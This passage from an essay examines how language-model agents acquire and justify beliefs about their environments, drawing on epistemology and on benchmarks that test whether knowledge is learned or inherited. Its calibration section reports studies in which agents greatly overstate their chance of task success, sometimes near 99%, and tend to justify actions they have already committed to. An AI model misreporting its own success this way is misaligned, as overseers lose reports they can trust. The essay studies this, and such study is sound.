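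An agent can also correct its forecasts without finding the right model. Foster and Hart prove that a simple procedure works on any sequence. Whenever the agent is about to give a forecast, it replaces it with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when it was about to give that same forecast. An agent that kept saying 90% about the worn latch would soon be saying about 60%, and its Brier score would fall from 0.33 towards 0.24. In the long run, the procedure removes at least the part of the score due to miscalibration. But it doesn't explain why the door sometimes sticks, or predict what would happen if somebody oiled the latch.

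A more cautious agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of one. If it isn't sure whether to trust its inherited prior, it can keep both Beta(99, 1) and the uniform prior, and after three successes report that the chance of a fourth is between 0.8 and 0.99. The width of the range shows how much still depends on the choice of prior. The agent can then pick the action with the best worst case.

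However, the set has to leave out some Beta priors. If it contains all of them, the range after three successes still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and no finite amount of data narrows it. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (1992) argues that convex sets, which contain every average of their members, can't express some natural constraints, and that an agent using them may accept bets resembling a Dutch book, a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Averaging can also remove independence. Two coins can be independent under each of two distributions but not under their average, because seeing one coin land heads may be evidence about which distribution is right.

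*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, extends this approach to agents that act. Kosoy told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that it is a mathematical framework for environments that are not among the agent's hypotheses. It uses *infradistributions*, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes as a generalisation of sets of probabilities. These let a hypothesis describe part of an environment and leave the rest unspecified. For example, a hypothesis might be that a push opens the door at least half the time, with no account of what determines the outcome of the other pushes. The agent plans for the worst environment that fits the description. A partial description is much easier to get right than a complete one, but planning for the worst can make an agent pass up good opportunities, and somebody still has to supply true descriptions.

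### How well calibrated are language-model agents?

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target for an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task, given everything so far. The paper uses this instead of the probability that the current step is correct, because long tasks usually have many valid solutions.

Language-model agents are heavily overconfident when measured against eventual success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changes to several files. The agents gave estimates before and after the work, and could read files but not the test results. *Last Step Matters* (2026) recorded agents' confidence throughout long tasks.

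| Study | When | Mean confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, GPT | After the work | 73% | 35% |
| The same, Gemini | After the work | 77% | 22% |
| The same, Claude | After the work | 61% | 27% |
| *Last Step Matters* | Halfway | 77% | 31% |
| The same | At the end | 65% | 31% |

Before the work began, Gemini's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. Agents were 5.5 times as likely to be confident about a failing task as to doubt a successful one. They were best calibrated when asked to look for faults in the finished work.

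*Last Step Matters* also reports the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the size of each group's gap between confidence and success rate. At both points, this error almost exactly equals the overall gap between mean confidence and success rate, which can happen only if the agents were overconfident, or at least not underconfident, in every group.

Stated confidence can still be informative. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of eliciting it and found that all three gave scores that were too high but useful for ranking cases by how likely the agent was to succeed. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. If so, a separate reviewer should help, as the adversarial reviews did.

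Most of these figures concern success at a task rather than predictions of what an action will do. An agent could know exactly how every button works and still overestimate its chance of winning. The results are therefore indirect evidence about agents' world models. The models in the February test are also older than those that now do best on ARC-AGI-3.

Calibration also depends on which predictions go into the average. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence and 900 come true. If 950 of the predictions concern familiar matters and 880 of those are right, only 20 of the 50 about a new environment are right. The agent is perfectly calibrated overall, but right only 40% of the time in the new environment. Correcting its confidence using the familiar cases would not fix this, because the agent is slightly underconfident on them.

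A mild version of this appears in *Blind Spots* (2026), which had models estimate their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal before starting. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, every model lowered its estimate, but by less than its success rate fell, so the gaps grew by 2 to 3 points. Both benchmarks contain the same general kind of task. A search in October 2026 found no study that compared an agent's calibration on familiar questions with its calibration in an environment with unfamiliar rules.

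An agent can collect this evidence itself by writing down a probability for the expected result before each action, which uses none of the interaction budget. If it made 20 predictions at 90% confidence and only 12 were correct, that would be a clear warning of overconfidence. A calibrated agent whose predictions were independent would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 2,400 sets of 20.

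## Can an inherited belief be justified?

An inherited belief can be justified if the people who produced the training data had contact with the relevant fact, or with enough similar facts. A belief about something none of them encountered is much harder to justify. Good calibration isn't enough to show that a belief is justified, because calibration concerns how often an agent is right, while justification also depends on why it is right.

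A language model controls a robot standing in the corridor of a building the robot has never visited. The model believes that Paris is the capital of France and that the door in front of the robot opens inwards. It has read about many doors, most of which opened into the room. Suppose both beliefs are true.

It isn't obvious what contact with Paris or the door would add. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a guide who has a true opinion about the road to Larissa, but has never travelled it, will get people there as well as one who has. But he adds that true opinions tend to be lost unless something secures them, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

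### Goldman's reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if it was caused by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and memory are usually reliable, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far off. Reasoning can't be expected to turn false premises into true conclusions, so it only has to be reliable when its premises are true. But for its conclusions to be justified, the beliefs it starts from must be justified too.

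The belief about Paris is easily justified on Goldman's account, because learning a fact from many documents and recalling it later is a reliable way to get capitals right. The model can't identify which documents it learned this from, but the account doesn't require it to. A person who has forgotten the evidence for a belief can still be justified in holding it if the evidence was good and memory preserved the belief.

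Whether the belief about the door passes depends on how one describes the process. If 95% of room doors open inwards, the process "assume that a room door opens inwards" is right 95% of the time. "Assume that an unfamiliar thing works in the usual way" may be right far less often, especially in places like the games of ARC-AGI-3. Both descriptions fit what the model did, and the difficulty of choosing between them is called the *generality problem*. Goldman admits that he cannot say exactly how broadly to describe a process, but he suggests that a process should accept inputs with any content, which favours the broader description.

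Reliability may also not be enough to justify a belief. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) discusses a reliable clairvoyant, whose beliefs most people would hesitate to call justified. A model that guessed correctly about strange buildings, when nobody had reason to expect it to, would be in a similar position. A record of its past predictions and their results could supply that reason.

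On Goldman's theory, two agents can hold the same belief with the same confidence, yet only one may be justified, because their beliefs have different histories. He also describes a weaker standard, Terminal-Phase Reliabilism, which an agent meets by reasoning soundly from whatever it already believed. Calibrated derivation is a standard of this weaker kind because it takes the agent's prior as given. Goldman thinks, however, that knowledge requires the whole history of the belief to be sound.

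### Nozick's sensitivity

Goldman judges a process by its results over many uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* contrasts this with local reliability, which concerns what would have happened in situations close to the actual one. Two well-known accounts of local reliability are theories of knowledge, but they help show what an inherited belief may lack.

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from a 1981 book, gives four conditions for a person S to know that p:

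1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

The third condition is *sensitivity*. In one of Nozick's examples, Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a real barn. Unknown to him, the region is full of papier-mâché imitations. Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because he would also have believed that an imitation was a barn.

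The belief about the door fails the third condition. If this door opened outwards, the model would have been trained on the same text and would still predict that it opens inwards. Once the robot pushes the door and it opens, the belief meets the condition, because an outward-opening door would have stayed shut and the model could have detected that. The belief was already true, but the push makes it depend on this particular door.

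A sensitive method is not always the more accurate one. Suppose the robot can also judge which way a door opens by looking at its hinges, and is right 90% of the time for either direction. Over 1,000 doors, the two methods would on average give the following results.

| Method | Right about 950 inward doors | Right about 50 outward doors | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "inwards" | 950 | 0 | 950 |
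| Go by the hinges | 855 | 45 | 900 |

The first method is more reliable but never detects an exception. An agent can combine the two methods using Bayes' rule. If the hinges suggest that the door opens outwards, the odds in favour of "inwards" fall from 19:1 to 19:9, a probability of 68%. If they suggest "inwards", the odds rise to 171:1, a probability of over 99%. The best guess is "inwards" in both cases, so looking at the hinges won't change which way the robot tries first, but the robot will know when to be ready to pull.

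Whether the belief about Paris is sensitive depends on which alternative is closest to what actually happened. If France had put its capital in Lyon centuries ago, the training text would have reflected that, and the model would believe Lyon was the capital. If France had moved its capital last month, a model with fixed weights and no access to news would still answer "Paris". The second alternative arguably requires a smaller change to history. Nozick doesn't commit to a theory of closeness, so his account leaves open which alternative is closest.

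The fourth condition requires a belief to survive misleading evidence that the believer could easily have encountered. Nozick borrows an example from Gilbert Harman in which newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One citizen misses every denial and still believes the truth. Nozick would not say that this citizen knows the dictator is dead, because the citizen would have believed the denials had he seen them. The models in *ClashEval* that gave up correct answers after reading an altered document have the same weakness, which matters most where such documents are common.

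### Sosa's safety

Sosa (1999), in *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore*, reversed the third condition. S's belief that p is *safe* if, were S to believe that p, p would be true or, less formally, if S could not easily have been wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the other main defenders of this idea are Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard.

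The sensitivity and safety conditions differ in how they treat remote possibilities. Most people believe that they aren't floating in a tank while psychologists feed them artificial experiences. Anyone in such a tank would believe the same, so the belief isn't sensitive. But it is safe if nothing like this could easily have happened.

*Modal Security* (2020) points out that both conditions must keep the method of forming the belief fixed. The model's method is to answer from its training text. Its belief that Paris is the capital is safe because so many documents say so that a different sample of them, or a reworded question, would seldom produce another answer. A belief based on a single web page would be less safe, because a slightly different sample could have omitted the page and left the model to guess.

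The belief about the door is unsafe if the builders could easily have hung it the other way. But if a strictly enforced regulation requires every bedroom door in the hotel to open inwards, the belief is safe, although it still isn't sensitive. Inherited knowledge can therefore cover a particular object that nobody has written about, as long as a general rule leaves little room for exceptions.

Safety may be too strict for beliefs people get from one another. In an example by the philosopher Juan Comesaña, Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a party down the left road. If Michael appears, she will give him the same directions and then phone the host, who will move the party. One guest, who nearly came disguised as Michael, asks the way and gets a true answer. The guest seems to know where the party is, but could easily have formed a false belief.

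### Testimony

Much of the model's training text about Paris draws on the accounts of people who live there, govern it or have visited. If testimony can pass on knowledge, the model can benefit from their contact with the city without having any of its own. Philosophers have long disagreed about when a listener is entitled to rely on testimony.

In 1748, Hume argued that people trust witnesses because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts, and that they should put less trust in kinds of report that have a worse record. Thomas Reid disagreed in 1764. He argued that children believe what they hear long before they have any such experience, and that if they waited for it they would never learn enough to check anyone. He thought that people are naturally disposed both to tell the truth and to believe others, and that experience later teaches them where to be careful.

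A language model in pretraining resembles Reid's child, except that it can compare documents only with one another, not with what they describe. Agreement between documents is weak evidence if their writers copied from the same source. An agent that acts can make the comparison Hume wanted by recording how often its predictions about each kind of thing come true. Reid would let the agent rely on its training until that record gives it a reason not to, whereas Hume would require the record first.

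Neither view does much to justify a belief about the door, because nobody has testified about it. The model is generalising from testimony about other doors, which is an induction however trustworthy the witnesses were.

### Arguments from a belief's origin

Explaining why someone holds a belief is not always an objection to it, though "You only believe that because it was in your training data" sounds like one. White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and also gives his grounds for it.

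The argument from origins works when the cause of a belief has no connection with its truth. Suppose someone learns that their belief in life on Mars came from a pill that gives everyone who takes it that belief. There may still be life on Mars, but they no longer have a reason to think so. The belief about Paris is different, since the documents describe Paris as the capital largely because it is.

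GPT-5.5's belief that the game ls20 was Breakout is more like the pill case. Breakout was in the model's training data because many people have played it, and its popularity has nothing to do with the rules of ls20.

The argument only partly undermines the model's belief about the door. The model's training data reflects how builders usually hang doors, which justifies 95% confidence. If the model's confidence is 99.9%, its training doesn't justify the excess, and learning where the belief came from should lower it to 95%.

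*Modal Security* concerns the principle that evidence which doesn't show a belief to be false can undermine it only by giving a reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. The mere fact that a model learned something from text gives little reason to doubt it. Evidence that developers had rewarded the model for agreeing with its users would give a reason to doubt any belief that matched a user's opinion.

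If an objection applied to everything a model inherited from training, the model could not answer it. It would have to judge whether its training was reliable without using anything it learned there, including how to read.

### Symbol grounding and the octopus

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that a model trained only on text has any beliefs about Paris or doors. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*, which he compared to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols. He concluded that some symbols must connect to things through an ability to perceive and sort them.

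Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020. They imagined two people, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually starts to answer in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander, under attack by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to suggest, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

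In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that words can refer to things the speaker has never encountered. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely states that he proved arithmetic incomplete (Gödel did). When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false, but it is still about Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be referring to anyone. A language model's training text has the same kind of history as Luke's sentence, so the model's words may refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this, because it depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense.

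*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that history helps determine what words refer to but holds that a speaker's intentions also matter. If so, whether a language model's words refer depends partly on what kind of intention is required. Luke intends to speak about whoever proved incompleteness but still refers to Peano, so the required intention does not seem to be one based on detailed beliefs. An intention simply to use a name as other people do would be easier to attribute to a language model.

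The octopus argument can survive this reply. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a system's words have the right relation to things, but they note that Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a system can *learn* that relation from text alone. The octopus might refer to coconuts and still be unable to recognise one. Its helplessness also depends on how little it has read. Present-day language models can offer plenty of advice about bears because people have written it down, though they can't learn from old text where a particular bear is standing.

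Referring to something does not justify a belief about it either, since Luke refers to Peano and is wrong about him. Reference also works differently for the two beliefs. "Paris" refers to the city through a long history of use, while "the door in front of me" picks out a door only because of where the robot is. To have any belief about that particular door, the model needs at least to observe it.

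### Do language models know things?

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. It adds that a dialogue system built around such a model cannot fully take part in human talk about truth, because it does not inhabit the world its users share. This argument is harder to apply to an agent that pushes a door, sees it stay shut and changes its next prediction.

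*Defining Knowledge* (2024) restates five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models. One follows Crispin Sartwell, for whom knowledge is simply true belief. A lucky guess doesn't count, because a guess isn't a belief, and nobody can hold a belief without related ones. By this definition, the model knows that Paris is the capital of France. It also knows that the door opens inwards, if it is confident and has related beliefs, such as that it should push. An agent deciding whether to test the door needs a stricter standard, because it can't tell its true beliefs from its false ones by confidence alone.

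### Beliefs that humans inherit

If inheriting a belief ruled out justification, people would know very little, because they inherit most of their beliefs too. They know their own birthdays, for example, though nobody remembers being born. Some expectations may even be innate, such as those about solid objects that Spelke attributed to infants.

A good reply to anyone who rejects inherited beliefs in general is that evolution involved contact with the world, since animals with badly mistaken expectations about cliffs left fewer descendants. But evolution favoured beliefs that helped survival, which need not be true. If failing to notice a snake does 100 times as much harm as jumping away from a stick, an animal does better to jump whenever the chance of a snake is above about 1%. An animal that believed there was a snake every time it jumped could be wrong in nearly every case and still do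 well.

Language models have a similar problem. Pretraining rewards them for predicting what people write, which is often but not always true, so learning a popular misconception can improve their predictions.

Humans have an advantage over a model with fixed weights and no means of observation, because they can check their inherited beliefs against the things those beliefs describe. A child who has been told that the stove is cold can touch it and find out whether that is true. An agent that can act and revise its beliefs can do the same, at least for things within its reach.

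### What inheritance cannot justify

Training data cannot justify a confident belief about a fact it could not have contained, unless some general rule settles that fact. Many local facts are like this. What a model has read can justify 95% confidence about which way a door opens, but no confident belief about the code to its lock. The same goes for events after the training data ends, such as the building manager changing the code this morning.

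Outdated facts are harder to recognise than missing ones, because the training data contains them. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back to Astana in 2022. A model whose training data ended in 2021 could have learned "Nur-Sultan" by a reliable process from honest and well-informed writers. The belief was true at the time, and nothing about it would distinguish it from the model's belief that Paris is the capital of France. On Goldman's account, a justified belief can be false, so the model was justified in forming this one even though the name later changed. But it should become less confident in the belief once it learns that several years have passed.

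How much confidence an agent should lose in an inherited belief as it ages depends on how quickly facts of that kind change. If one of the world's roughly 200 countries moved or renamed its capital every two years, an average belief about a capital would have about a 2.5% chance of being out of date ten years after training. A door may be locked and unlocked several times in a day, so even an accurate record from yesterday is little evidence of whether it is locked now. An agent can inherit knowledge about these rates of change and use it to decide which of its other inherited beliefs to check first.

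## How can one test where a model's beliefs came from?

Before an agent can check its inherited beliefs, someone has to find out which of its beliefs are inherited. A belief's accuracy doesn't show where it came from. In the Block task, most runs ended with the right rule about the edge of the row, although no recording had tested it. Most published tests measure only whether an agent knows how its environment works, not whether it learned this from the environment. A *provenance test* is an experiment that shows whether a belief depends on training data or on the agent's own observations.

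### WorldTest and AutumnBench

A high score in a game is weak evidence that an agent understands the game, because it may have memorised a winning routine. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called WorldTest that separates learning from testing. In the interaction phase, the agent explores an environment without goals or rewards. It can reset the environment at any time and decides when to stop. It knows what type of test will follow, but not the details. In the test phase, it gets a goal in an environment derived from the one it explored. Its score depends only on what it does there, not on its internal workings, so people and software can take the same test.

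AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of sandcastles and growing plants, Atari-style games, and the strategy game Nim. Seventeen of the worlds involve chance. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 tasks.

- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent watches a recording with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
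- In *change detection*, one of the rules changes while the agent is playing, and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late report and nothing for a premature one.
- In *planning*, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without using resets.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than the models in every environment and on all three kinds of test.

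People also explored differently from the models. They reset at least once in every environment, whereas Claude never reset in 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. The overlap between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is a controlled experiment. If a lamp goes out after an agent presses a button and waits, the agent can reset and wait without pressing to see whether the button mattered. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that resetting caused the better scores.

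Their other measure of exploration is harder to interpret. Resets and waiting made up about 25% of people's actions and less than 7% of each model's. But these shares are based on distinct actions, so clicking on a wider range of cells lowers an agent's share of resets. The human version of the game also ran in real time and recorded a wait whenever a person did nothing.

The models often failed to revise rules that the evidence had refuted. In masked-frame tests, they sometimes recognised that the recording contradicted a rule they had learned while exploring, but used the rule anyway. The failure to revise therefore isn't limited to beliefs from training.

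The comparison between people and models is heavily biased in favor of people. Twenty people tried each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results. On a task marked right or wrong, five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks. Each model had only one run per problem. A model that solved a problem on a quarter of its tries would average 25%, but it would have about a 59% chance of full marks if the team scored 20 of its runs the way they scored people. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because many paid participants seemed to make little effort. That percentile shows what engaged people can do, but it probably exaggerates the gap between a typical person and a model.

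In 25 of the environments, scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive. In the other 18 they did not, which Warrier and colleagues take as a sign that more computation won't be enough. This evidence is weak because it compares five different models rather than one model given different amounts of computation. All five models also date from 2025. Leading models have since improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, so the older models' results on AutumnBench are a poor guide to how current ones would score.

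A model that already knows Nim from its training might pass the Nim tests without exploring, so even a perfect score would not show where its knowledge came from. To find out, testers would have to compare that score with the model's score when it skips the interaction phase.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Testers can also learn what an agent knows by asking it to choose between goals. Suppose a robot's grip on a wet glass holds 70% of the time, and a tester wants to know whether the robot has learned this. The tester asks it to grip the glass 100 times and lets it choose at the start whether to aim for at most k successful grips or more than k. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 80. If it switches at about 70, the tester can infer a success rate of about 70% from its choices, without watching any grips.

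Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use choices of this kind to prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Let n be the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, defined so that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then for n greater than 1:

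|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and n at 101, the error is at most 0.075. Making the goals about four times as long halves this bound. Long goals can also compensate for poor performance. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of 1,001 steps, the error is still at most 0.071.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a trapdoor opens on 1 step in 1,000, the agent with goals of 101 steps could be wrong about that probability by as much as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so it may know almost nothing about the trapdoor.

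The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the whole state, and that the rules never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out, for example, a door that locks permanently behind the agent. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn in an environment it can only partly see.

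The agent must also be able to pursue goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action. They construct such an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are.

In an experiment, the procedure worked somewhat better than the theorem guarantees. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from a record of random actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. But the average error of the recovered model was low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

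The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was trained, so it doesn't show where the model came from. A robot whose programmer had measured the grip beforehand would make the same choices as one that had learned from dropping glasses. Testers could investigate the source by running the procedure before and after the robot practiced. If it switched at 90 before it had touched a glass and at 70 after 50 attempts, the attempts would be the obvious explanation for the change.

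### Accurate orbits without the force law

An agent can predict very well in one setting without learning the rules that would help it in another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

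Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network extrapolated from a little data on a new task. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should need few examples to learn any simple quantity that depends on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They trained it further on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time when the team applied it to a model that had the true masses and positions as inputs.

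Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. Their top choice of move was legal at least about 90% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned little about the board beyond which moves were legal. On new tasks that depended on the board, the pretrained transformer was no better than one with random starting weights at giving the same answer for identical boards (0.70 and 0.71). It was worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

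In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the orbit result to how Vafa's team encoded the planets' positions. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent and only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise during training, which taught their networks to recover from small errors, and varied how many past positions a network could see.

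| Past positions available | Ellipse readable from the network's activity (R²) | Forces readable from the network's activity (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network represented each orbit as an ellipse, much as Johannes Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, but it represented the forces that Newton described when it was given only two. Two positions are enough because, under Newton's laws, the next position depends only on the current one and the one before.

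The network that fitted ellipses made the better long-range predictions, so a network can learn a world model, in the sense used here, without learning the force law. The difference between fitting ellipses and learning forces should appear when the environment changes. If a second star entered the system, the planets would leave their ellipses, but the force law would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would handle unfamiliar cases better. They also studied a simpler problem and measured what can be read from a network's internal activity, not how it learns a new task, so their networks might still fail the test that Vafa and colleagues used.

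All these networks started with random weights, so everything they learned came from the data the teams gave them. A language model that plays a new game well, however, could have learned the rules from the game or from its training text.

### Familiar and altered rules, with and without interaction

The simplest test is to question the agent about the rules before it acts. If it already knows them, as Claude Opus 5 did in one puzzle, it didn't learn them by playing. The test is less useful when the agent answers badly. A model may fail to recognise a game from its description, then recognise it after one key press and recall all the other rules from training. Its score would rise sharply, although it had learned little more than which game it was playing.

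Testers can also change a game's rules to separate recognition from learning. Suppose a sliding-block game has two versions. In the familiar one, walls stop the blocks. In the altered one, a block that hits a wall reappears on the opposite side. The testers ask an agent to predict the results of 100 moves, each with four possible answers, and choose only moves that give different results in the two versions. The percentages below are invented.

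| Correct predictions (invented numbers) | No interaction | After 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rules | 85% | 95% |
| Altered rules | 10% | 75% |

Before any interaction, the agent cannot tell the versions apart, so it gives the same answers for both. Its accuracy drops from 85% under the familiar rules to 10% under the altered ones, which shows that it expects the familiar rules. This expectation makes its predictions under the altered rules worse than guessing, which would score 25%. The agent has not yet observed anything, so the expectation must be inherited or built in.

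Under the altered rules, 20 actions raise the score from 10% to 75%. The agent's training is the same in both cases, so training alone can't explain the increase. This comparison is the best evidence that the agent derived something from the game.

Accuracy under the familiar rules rose by 10 points, from 85% to 95%, out of a possible 15. The interaction removed 67% of the agent's errors there and 72% under the altered rules, so the agent seems to have made similar use of its experience in both. With 100 predictions per cell, the 10-point increase has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

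After the interaction, the agent still does 20 points worse under the altered rules than under the original ones. Its inherited belief may be interfering, or the altered rules may be harder to learn. Testers could check by giving both versions to a learner that starts with random weights. If that learner also does about 20 points worse under the altered rules, inheritance probably isn't the cause.

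An ordinary benchmark reports only a number like the 95%. An agent could reach that number by learning all the rules through play or by knowing nearly all of them beforehand.

### Choosing rules that no training data could supply

An altered rule is a good test only if the agent didn't also learn that rule in training. In many arcade games, objects that leave one side of the screen return on the other, so a language model might switch to this rule after a single unexpected observation. Its new belief would still be derived, because it used the observation to choose between the two rules. But choosing a rule learned in training is much easier than working out a new one.

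Testers can prevent this by drawing the rule at random. Suppose they randomly assign the four arrow keys to four directions. There are 24 possible assignments, and nothing in the training data can favour the right one. An agent that starts with no preference among them has 4.6 bits of uncertainty. If it ends up predicting every key correctly, it either got those 4.6 bits from the game or made a guess that had a 1-in-24 chance of being right. Three presses are enough to learn the assignment, since the fourth key must have the remaining direction.

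This measures only the part of the rule that the testers drew at random. The agent could learn the assignment in three presses because it already assumed that each key moves something in one direction and always does the same thing. A learner without those assumptions would need many more presses, but the test doesn't measure how much this inherited knowledge helped.

Several published experiments alter a game or an image. The AXIOM team changed objects' colours in the middle of a game, and Vo and colleagues added a stripe to a familiar logo. AutumnBench's change-detection task alters a rule while the agent is playing. A model might know the original rule from training, but it can't know in advance when the rule will change.

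### Renaming actions and objects

A name can reveal a rule before the agent has tried anything. An agent that reads "lava" has good reason to stay away, so testers may replace such names with neutral ones like "object 3". If performance then falls, the agent probably got part of its knowledge from the names.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* includes a limited version of this test. Giving generic names to the classes in the code that describes a state had no detectable effect on the programs that the language model wrote. But the class names were only one clue to what things in the environment were, and performance fell when the team withheld other clues. The renaming result alone therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the recorded observations. Renaming can miss an inherited belief whenever the agent has another clue, such as the layout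 of the screen or the wording of the task.

The test can also give a false alarm. People find it harder to keep track of "object 3" and "object 7" than of a key and a door, and language models may too. A lower score after renaming could therefore mean only that the game became harder to follow.

Testers can learn more about how an agent weighs its evidence by using misleading labels. They might swap the labels "left" and "right" and count the presses before the agent's predictions match the movement it sees. An agent that adjusts after two presses treats the label as a hint. If it still predicts the wrong direction after ten, it is giving the label far too much weight.

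### Falsifying the feedback

Testers can also change what an agent observes to check whether it derived a belief from its observations. Suppose they give two copies of an agent a button that toggles a lamp. One copy gets accurate reports, while the other is told after every press that the lamp hasn't changed. If both copies end up believing that the button toggles the lamp, their observations can't be the reason. This test is close to an experimental version of Nozick's sensitivity condition.

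An agent cannot distinguish reports that are always false in the same way from an altered rule. Occasional false reports instead test how much weight the agent gives to a single observation. Suppose each report is accurate 90% of the time, whichever of two opposite rules is true. After twenty reports in favour of one rule and then one against it, the likelihood ratio is still 9^19 to 1 in favour of the first rule, so the contrary report should make almost no difference. An agent that changes its mind after that report is overreacting to the latest evidence.

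An agent may also be right to reject false feedback. If it has good reason to trust its knowledge of lamps, a faulty sensor may at first be the better explanation for the reports. If its belief about the button doesn't change, testers should therefore check whether its belief about the sensor has.

Accepting the feedback also doesn't show where the original belief came from. Models in *ClashEval* gave up correct answers that they had learned in training rather than derived from anything they had observed.

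### Deleting an agent's notes

When an agent keeps what it learns in files, testers can delete one piece of knowledge and leave the rest intact. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, did this with agents that had spent 30 hours on a simulated island. Each of the 13 agents had its own copy of the island and ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, a coding assistant. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored but gave them no task. The island had raised platforms, a high point called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

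Every hour, the software cleared the agent's context and reset the island. An agent could keep what it had learned only by writing it in its memory files. Afterwards, the team gave each agent four goals, with one hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 copies whose memory files were empty.

| Goal | After 30 hours | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
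| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
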